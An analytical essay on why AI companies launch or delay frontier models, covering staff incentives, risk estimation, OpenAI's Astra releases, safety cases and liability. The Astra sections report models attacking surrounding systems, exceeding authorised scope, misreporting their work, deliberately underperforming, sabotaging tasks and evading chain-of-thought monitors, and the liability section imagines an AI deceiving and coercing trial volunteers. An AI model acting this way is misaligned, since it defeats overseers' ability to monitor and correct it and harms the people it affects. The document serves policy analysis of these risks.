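Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none when the company restructured in October 2025. He therefore had no direct stake that could explain OpenAI's releases up to then, though he has invested in companies that do business with it. Many of his colleagues do own shares, and in October 2025 current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion worth to investors. Google DeepMind's leaders work for Alphabet, whose share price depends on much more than Gemini.

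Equity can also discourage staff from speaking out. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had used its exit agreements to threaten departing employees with losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. This is evidence that a company used pay to suppress criticism, but it is weaker evidence that pay influenced any particular launch.

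### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic because of concerns about AI safety. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

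Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before they own any of the shares they receive as pay. Coxon left after four months, before he owned any, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon, explained his own departure a few days later. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026) quotes Benton as saying he wanted to inform the public from outside.

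Coxon worried that Anthropic would compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, because people cut corners when they are under pressure to race. He had not seen the company do this. His resignation is therefore evidence of how an insider saw the company's incentives, but not of a reckless release.

He also did not think money was the main reason his colleagues stayed. He said many people at OpenAI had not taken the danger seriously, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first (reported in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*). Samuel Marks, a research lead at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

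By July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that says each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. But few people would volunteer that their own shares affect their judgement, so the statement doesn't rule out pay as a motive.

Anthropic replied to Coxon that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and said it supported a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace releases together. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported that both companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital. Anthropic answered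 that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI cited its recent pause in training.

### A reputation for safety as a business asset

Executives can benefit from a delay if looking cautious helps their company raise money. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a delay, although several other causes could explain the increase. A reputation for safety also attracts researchers. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its work on safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

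Harm can destroy such a reputation. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that when drug and car companies recalled products, their shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recall. Shares in competing companies fell too. An AI company therefore has a commercial reason to avoid accidents that the public can trace to it, but a rival's carelessness may also hurt it.

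Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to its business. This gives Amodei a reason to keep his promises about safety, but a reputation for slow or weak products could also hurt the company.

A company that takes a stand can also lose customers. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Donald Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

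Thezvi describes a reply to Calvin in which Amodei defended Anthropic by citing some of its costly choices: the delay of Mythos, strict filters against biological misuse, the military dispute and the refusal to sell to firms based in China. Thezvi accepts that these were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Amodei's reply shows that an executive can claim some credit for a delay even when nobody knows whether it prevented anything, which weakens the asymmetry of blame.

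### The November statement

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics attacked this reputation in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its safety image to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its own pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

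At least 80 people signed the petition, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, thought the petition's wording was vague enough for almost anyone to sign.

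Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) says the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement, though the center's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the center joined the coalition. The group accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropping its promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

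The first two charges are largely consistent with the company's prospectus and policies, but people can disagree about whether the conduct they describe makes the company unsafe. The evidence for the third is more mixed. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, a California bill, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but didn't formally support it. A year later, the company publicly supported another California safety law, SB 53. The Center for AI Safety argues that Anthropic supports rules it already meets and resists those that would limit its plans.

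Some signatories had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. But the statement may understate the criticism. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said some organisations privately agreed but did not sign because they feared losing funding or damaging relationships.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, but its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had earlier denied that the February policy change was a U-turn. At the Nasdaq's opening bell the next day, Amodei said the company would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Anthropic's reputation depends more on the delays it announces than on how much danger they remove, because outsiders can see when it changes a policy or postpones a launch but cannot easily check whether it has waited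 long enough.

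## Deciding without a risk estimate

The executives who decide how long to wait before launching cannot measure the remaining danger. The lack of an estimate usually favours launching, because of how companies calculate whether to launch, who bears the burden of proof, and how useful another test seems.

### A blank counts as zero

A revenue forecast goes into the company's calculation as a figure, while a danger that nobody can quantify goes into a caveat beside it. On the illustrative figures used earlier, an early launch earns the company $20 billion and a catastrophe costs it $1.2 trillion in equity. The result depends on what somebody types into the cell for the chance of catastrophe:

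| Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of the early launch |
|---|---|
| Left blank | +$20 billion |
| 0.1 per cent | +$18.8 billion |
| 1 per cent | +$8 billion |
| 2 per cent | −$4 billion |

Leaving the cell blank gives the same answer as entering zero, although few people at the company would defend zero as an estimate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains why the company considered GPT-6 Astra ready for release, also gives no figure for the danger that remains. It reports some test results to a tenth of a per cent, but says only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

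Executives can still refuse to launch a model when they are warned that its catastrophic risk cannot be quantified. But if every advanced model comes with that warning, they cannot refuse every time and stay in business, so they may get used to disregarding it.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose testers run 300 realistic trials of a model and see no dangerous act. By the 3/*n* rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of dangerous acts is below 1 per cent. A company that launches unless it finds evidence of danger would release the model, but one that requires evidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would hold it back, because it would need about 30,000 trials with no dangerous act.

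The first rule also rewards a company for testing less. If a model does something dangerous in 1 trial out of 100, a company that runs 10 trials has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. With 300 trials, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Under the second rule, a company that tests too little cannot launch.

Since 1938, American law has required drug companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new medicine. AI companies have mostly set their own burden of proof in their frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI set a fairly demanding one in August 2026, when it strengthened its protections because it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. That burden applied only to the model's capability, and OpenAI relied on its own judgement to decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

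A strict burden of proof also does harm, as the slow approval of medicines showed. Nobody can prove that a technology is completely safe, so a rule that demanded proof would ban every new technology. It makes more sense to ask for stronger evidence when the possible loss is larger, but a company that counts only its own losses will ask for too little.

### What a weak test is worth

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a finished model is dangerous. A launch would then cost the company $1.2 trillion and the public $10 trillion. The company can run one more test, but the delay would cost $15 billion. The test is worth

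chance of danger × share of dangers the test catches × loss avoided

| Share of dangers the test catches | Value to the company | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | $36 billion | $300 billion |
| 5 per cent | $3 billion | $25 billion |

The company runs the stronger test because it is worth $21 billion more than the delay costs, and skips the weak one because it is worth $12 billion less. Waiting is in the company's interest only if a test catches at least 25 per cent of dangers, but the public benefits from waiting for one that catches just 3 per cent, so even the weak test is worth running for the public. A company therefore has less reason to wait when the science of testing is poor, even though it knows less about what it is releasing.

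The 5 per cent chance of danger is a guess. At 1 per cent, even the stronger test is worth only $7.2 billion to the company, so a manager who wants to launch can win the argument by proposing a lower number that nobody can disprove.

The calculation simplifies by assuming that a dangerous model always causes the catastrophe, that the company can fix whatever a test finds at no extra cost, that the delay costs the public as much as it costs the company, and that tests raise no false alarms. If the weak test flagged 5 per cent of safe models as well as 5 per cent of dangerous ones, a flagged model would be no more likely to be dangerous than any other.

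It also assumes that launching without the test is better than never launching. An untested launch carries an expected loss of $60 billion for the company and $500 billion for the public. If the model is worth less than $500 billion to the public, the best choice may be to hold it back even if it passes the weak test, because passing lowers the chance of danger only from 5 to 4.8 per cent. Passing the stronger test lowers it to 2.1 per cent.

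### Waiting for a better test

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, explains why waiting can be worthwhile. It considers a developer who can build on wild land now or later, but can never restore the land. Suppose a dam is worth $10 million and the valley it would flood is worth either $4 million or $14 million, with equal probability. On average the valley is worth $9 million, so building now gains $1 million. If the developer waits a year and learns the valley's value, she builds only if it is worth $4 million. She then gains $6 million half the time, or $3 million on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than $2 million.

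An AI company can also wait while researchers improve a test. Suppose a further delay costing $15 billion might turn the 5 per cent test into the 60 per cent one. Waiting is worthwhile for the company only if the work has at least a 71 per cent chance of success, whereas a chance of about 5.5 per cent is enough to make it worthwhile for the public.

Arrow and Fisher's argument depends on the decision being irreversible, and releasing an AI model is only partly irreversible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights have been published or stolen, or undo a pandemic that the model helped cause. The argument also depends on the company learning something while it waits. If six more weeks bring no better tests or safeguards, the company has lost that time and faces the same decision.

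### The most optimistic company decides

The problem gets worse when several companies can each release a similar model. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member has often made the largest mistake.

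Suppose releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and each of five companies has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.84⁵ = 58 per cent

This can happen even if all five want only what is best for the public. The profit motive makes it more likely.

Unquantified risks make the curse stronger. Suppose a release is worth −1 on some scale, and the errors in companies' estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each company then has a 16 per cent chance of misjudging the release. If poorer evidence doubles the standard deviation, that chance rises to 31 per cent, and the chance that at least one company goes ahead rises to 84 per cent.

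Real companies read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are correlated. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance would stay at 16 per cent however many companies there were.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should defer more to the group. If a release needed the agreement of three of the five companies, the chance of a harmful one would fall from 58 to about 3 per cent. Giving every company a veto would go too far. If each had a 16 per cent chance of misjudging a beneficial release, at least one would block it 58 per cent of the time. A company can also defer without a formal vote by asking why its rivals have held back a similar model and whether they know something it does not.

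### Why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made two opposite release decisions within a month in 2026. In one of them, announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI still said that it would eventually release Astra.

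By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, the model found and used two others that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a file.

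OpenAI launched it two days later, 27 days after the company's first warning. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "over the coming days". OpenAI at first reserved the advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers.

OpenAI based its case for going ahead on safeguards and a comparison with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, against 59 per cent for Sol. It also gave both models very hard tasks, modelled on the ones that had led to the Hugging Face attack, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. The launch post gives 48 per cent for Sol in what seems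 to be the same evaluation, so it may describe a different version from the post that gives 56 per cent.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a very different result before the launch. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of AISI's runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. In some runs, Astra continued after the instructions had explicitly put the targets out of bounds. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have realised that it was in a simulation. Still, AISI's results suggest that Astra stays within its limits less well than Sol, which conflicts with the other set of tests.

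OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, also disclosed a weakness in the company's monitoring. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, and OpenAI wrote that this text was less revealing in Astra than in Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI added that its alignment tests showed Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in the first place.

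### Why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the reports did not name.

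The new model was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before it had finished a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it would carry on without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to balance persistence and restraint.

On the public evidence, the difference between the two models was how each compared with its predecessor. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored better than Sol on the company's own alignment tests, and shelved GPT-6.1, which scored worse than GPT-6 on at least two. OpenAI's stated reasons for the two decisions don't mention the chance of catastrophe. GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, while its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 concerned obedience and honesty and didn't include a new dangerous ability.

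Comparing a model with its predecessor is better than having no standard, but it can mislead when the new model is more capable. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol. If each such act did three times as much damage because Astra is more capable, the expected damage would still be about 50 per cent higher.

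Shelving GPT-6.1 probably also cost OpenAI less than shelving GPT-6 would have, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and selling well. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to fix the problem, since an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work harms the customer who pays for it. Eight days earlier, another of its models had got through a gap in the network controls. The decision is still evidence against a strong tendency to launch, because OpenAI held back a finished model without a numerical risk estimate while competing closely with Anthropic.

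OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after announcing that it had shelved GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The evidence on this model was mixed too. According to OpenAI's system card (the safety report published with a model), as reported in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better at evading the monitors in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

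Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed. OpenAI may have judged that GPT-6.2's lapse was smaller, or that its stronger monitoring made up for it. The company has not published the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met it.

### Restricted access as a middle course

A company can give a model to selected customers before a full launch. It then earns some revenue and can withdraw access if something goes wrong, so it keeps part of the option that Arrow and Fisher valued. Defenders also get time to find and repair flaws before attackers can use the same model. OpenAI, for example, planned to give only a separately approved group the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

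A company learns more when the restricted stage lasts longer. Suppose selected customers run 300,000 tasks in the first few days and none causes serious harm. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 in 100,000. If general users then run 100 million tasks, that rate would mean 1,000 serious incidents. A restricted stage of a few days, as with Astra, leaves little time to detect rare problems or repair software.

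The restriction also works only if people cannot get around it. If Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of disguised requests and ten attempts are independent, an attacker has a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one past the model. The real chance should be lower because OpenAI has other safeguards, including programs that screen for cyber abuse and stricter limits it can apply to suspicious accounts. Restricting access does not prevent someone from stealing the weights or the model from misbehaving inside the company.

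### Risk thresholds in aviation and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries set a risk threshold, a maximum acceptable probability of a defined harm. For airliners, American and European regulators generally accept a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour for each kind of catastrophic system failure. They derived this figure from accident records. Earlier airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators divided that rate among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures to get one in a billion for each.

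Manufacturers cannot test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers estimate its risk by combining the failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. An AI company could try the same calculation with its safeguards. Three safeguards that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss 1 in 1,000 if they failed independently. But they would miss 1 in 10 if the same attacks got past all three, and attackers look for methods that do this.

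US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Suppose a government allowed the whole AI industry a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and companies made 20 major releases a year. Each release could then add a risk of at most 1 in 200,000 on average. Neither laboratory tests nor the record of past releases could confirm a risk that low.

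In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds for release decisions, because risk estimates are not yet reliable. Setting capability thresholds this way would at least force a company to explain why it requires new safeguards at one level of capability and not at a lower one.

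### Whether invented numbers give false comfort

Many people object that a made-up probability is worse than none, because executives will forget how weak it is. For example, in 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, whose summary rated reactor accidents about as dangerous to the public as falling meteorites. Reviewers found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for the summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

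The study's overall risk figure gave false comfort, but the work of estimating it was useful. The study found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed much of the risk, at a time when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. A small leak and operators' mistakes later caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

Another problem with the objection is that a company that writes down no estimate in effect treats the risk as zero, in a way that nobody can challenge. It seems better for the company to write down a range and hold a model back if the upper end exceeds its threshold, but never launch merely because the middle looks low. This rule would stop some models that are in fact safe. It would also tempt managers to narrow the range, so people who want to launch should not be the ones who produce it.

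Structured surveys of experts can supply such a range, but not a consensus. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023), the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. Forecasters with strong records on other questions gave a median of 0.38 per cent, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Experts may do better with narrower questions, such as how much a particular model would shorten the work of a team trying to make a pathogen. Analysts can also ask experts test questions with known answers, then give more weight to those whose confidence matches their accuracy.

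### Safety cases

A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the company without requiring an overall risk estimate. The company has to give evidence for each step of its argument that the system is safe, so a reader can see which step is weakest.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a company can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or that other trustworthy AI systems vouch for it. OpenAI could not use the first argument for the cyber risks of GPT-6 Astra once it had placed the model at the Critical level, so it had to rely mostly on control and trust. A full safety case would have had to explain why control was still strong enough when the model could evade monitors on request, and why trust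 was justified when AISI's test results conflicted with OpenAI's.

A company can also write a safety case to support a decision it has already made. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A government inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the hazard that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The quality of a safety case therefore depends on who checks it and how free they are to reject it.

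### Pricing imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, let alone say how likely each thing is. In medicine, by contrast, researchers may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to recognise it. People also tend to assume that the worst future event will resemble the worst past one.

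Carpenter and colleagues propose adapting an exercise in which the US government requires insurers that cover terrorism to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One scenario puts a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 in the morning, with a stated wind speed and direction. Under their proposal, one team would regularly write AI scenarios in similar detail, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the process would start again with new scenarios.

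For example, underwriters might estimate that a week-long regional blackout has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, and that a pandemic has a 1 in 5,000 chance and would cost $5 trillion. The expected losses are $200 million and $1 billion a year. The $1.2 billion total is incomplete because it leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined, but executives can still compare it with the revenue forecast. They can also see that the pandemic deserves most of the attention in this example, even though it is less likely.

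Each detail added to a scenario makes it less probable but often makes it feel more convincing. This is a good reason to keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend. They expect the method to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because underwriters would have to give implausible stories low probabilities.

### A prospectus for the public

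Even a good estimate changes little if only the company sees it. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, notes that about 30 per cent of the prospectus describes risks, but only as possible harms to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Delaware law already requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, but Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's reports describe effort more than results.

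He would draw on a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Many of his examples are harms that have already happened, such as a Dutch fraud-detection program that wrongly flagged people. A list of past harms would leave out an unprecedented catastrophe, so the statement would also need scenarios and ranges like those underwriters could produce. For each major release, the statement could describe the worst outcomes the company considers plausible, how likely the company thinks they are, and what evidence would have made it wait.

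Anthropic warns investors that its own statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A company that had to publish a range of risk estimates would therefore have a reason to make it low or vague. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by protecting honest estimates in court and penalising companies that publish one figure but use another in their own decisions.

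## Liability, insurance and financial bonds

A company that expects to pay for harm caused by its models has a financial reason to hold back dangerous ones. In the earlier example, a company with $1.2 trillion in equity gains $20 billion from an early launch and breaks even at a 1.7 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe costs $5 trillion and society gains the same $20 billion, society breaks even at 0.4 per cent. Courts, insurers, investors and governments could lower the company's break-even probability towards society's, but each would need some estimate of the danger.

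### Negligence and strict liability

In most American accident cases, the victim has to prove negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand's classic test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a $50 million filter would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion cyberattack. The filter saves $100 million on average, so a company that leaves it out is negligent.

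Hand's test needs a probability of harm, which a court will rarely have for AI. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), courts in practice mostly compare a company's behaviour with its industry's best practices. If every frontier company leaves out the filter, a victim will struggle to show that any of them was careless. Courts also tend to ask whether the company omitted a particular precaution, and seldom whether it should have released the model at all.

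Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law should treat frontier AI development the same way. A company would then have to consider the danger that remains after it has taken every known precaution.

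If victims can prove negligence only some of the time, the company's break-even probability rises, as it does when a catastrophe is hard to trace. Strict liability would bring it back to 1.7 per cent but no lower, because the company cannot pay damages greater than its equity. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused their losses, and some companies might become too cautious.

### Weil's punitive damages

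Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) addresses the judgement-proof problem by proposing that companies pay damages for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would award these damages after a "near miss", a harm small enough for the company to pay for but caused by a failure that could have been far worse. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. A court would order the company to compensate them for their injuries and to pay punitive damages because deploying a system that would act this way risked an uninsurable disaster.

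Courts normally use punitive damages to punish malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would use them as a price. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. In simplified form, the award is

p × (L − E) / q

where p is the chance of catastrophe, L is the loss, E is the company's equity and q is the chance of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. Dividing by q makes up for the fact that the company pays only when there is a near miss.

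Suppose an early launch carries a 0.5 per cent chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance of a near miss that does $200 million of damage. The award would be 0.005 × $3.8 trillion / 0.1, or $190 billion. The company has a 10 per cent chance of paying it, so the award adds $19 billion to the company's expected losses, on top of $6 billion from the catastrophe itself. The table leaves out the ordinary compensation for the near miss, which averages only $20 million.

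| Rule | Expected cost to the company | Value of the early launch to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $6 billion | +$14 billion |
| Punitive damages of up to nine times compensation | $6.2 billion | +$13.8 billion |
| Weil's punitive damages | $25 billion | −$5 billion |

Society also loses $5 billion on average from this launch, so the last rule gives the company the right incentive. It lowers the company's break-even probability to 0.4 per cent, the same as society's.

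The middle row is close to what American courts allow now. In 2003, the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 950 times compensation. In 2007, the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law greatly limits punitive damages. Some of the limits are constitutional, so a new statute might not be enough to remove them.

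### Whether small harms share causes with large ones

The proposal depends on near misses and catastrophes having the same causes. If a company can cheaply prevent the near misses alone, it can avoid the charge without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the company in the example cuts the chance of a near miss from 10 to 1 per cent and leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. If the award stays at $190 billion, the expected charge falls from $19 billion to $1.9 billion, and the launch is again worth about $12 billion to the company. A court that knew about the change could raise the award to $1.9 trillion, but the company could not pay that much.

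Weil concedes this danger in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes giving heavy weight to the elasticity between the two harms, which measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when a company reduces the smaller harm. The award for an accident should be large if precautions that halve that kind of accident would also halve the catastrophic risk, and small if they would barely affect that risk.

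The attack on Hugging Face seems a good candidate for a large damages award, because agents that break out of a test and into another company's computers show a failure of control that could do much more harm in a stronger model. By contrast, a case in which a chatbot libels somebody is probably weak evidence about the chance of a pandemic.

Some catastrophes may come with no earlier near miss for a court to punish, for example if a model hides its aims until it can act on them successfully. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability does not deal well with uninsurable risks of this kind. He also accepts that it would not be feasible to hold a company liable for what its rivals do when its progress pushes them to move faster and take less care.

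### Whether a court could set the award

The award is proportional to p, which nobody knows. If informed guesses range from 0.01 to 1 per cent, the award in the example could range from $3.8 billion to $380 billion. The judge would also have to estimate q and the size of a disaster that did not happen.

Courts can deter companies without being right every time, as long as they are right on average. If a company thinks awards of $3.8 billion and $380 billion are equally likely, it expects to pay about $192 billion on average, almost the same as in the example. But an optimistic executive will expect courts to agree with her. A court would have an advantage over a regulator who must decide before a launch, because it could examine what went wrong and read the company's internal documents.

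Awards as large as $190 billion would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, which are the best evidence about larger dangers. Weil's scheme would therefore need strict reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers.

Many companies could not pay such an award. Weil wants insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announced by Harvard College (2026). But Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, roughly a tenth of the award in the example. California and New York also generally forbid insurers from paying punitive damages. The proposal would work best for very rich companies, and for dangers that produce frequent near misses, because these allow smaller awards.

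Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung consider liability useful mainly for filling gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that companies impose risks on others without paying for them. Weil is right that liability could do this for harms a company can afford to compensate. For larger harms, his argument depends on courts making estimates that the companies say they cannot make.

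### When insurers make an industry safer

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It can charge careless customers more, inspect them, require precautions or refuse to cover them. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company that no longer pays for its own accidents has less reason to avoid them. Trout asks when insurers reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. He works for an AI insurance company but reports that it did not fund the research.

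His answer depends partly on whether companies were too careless to begin with. A post for the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, a benefit that its owner doesn't count but an insurer covering the whole neighbourhood does. American car insurers similarly paid for a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

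Trout finds that insurers do most to reduce risk when they have a few large customers, specialise in one industry and would suffer badly from a single accident. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, have a particularly good record. Clear, strict liability helps because an insurer can otherwise save money by helping its customer escape blame in court. Insurers do worse with harms that take decades to appear, and with deliberate crimes, because attackers change their methods. Their difficulty with crime is a serious limitation for AI, where much of the feared damage would come from criminals or hostile states using a model.

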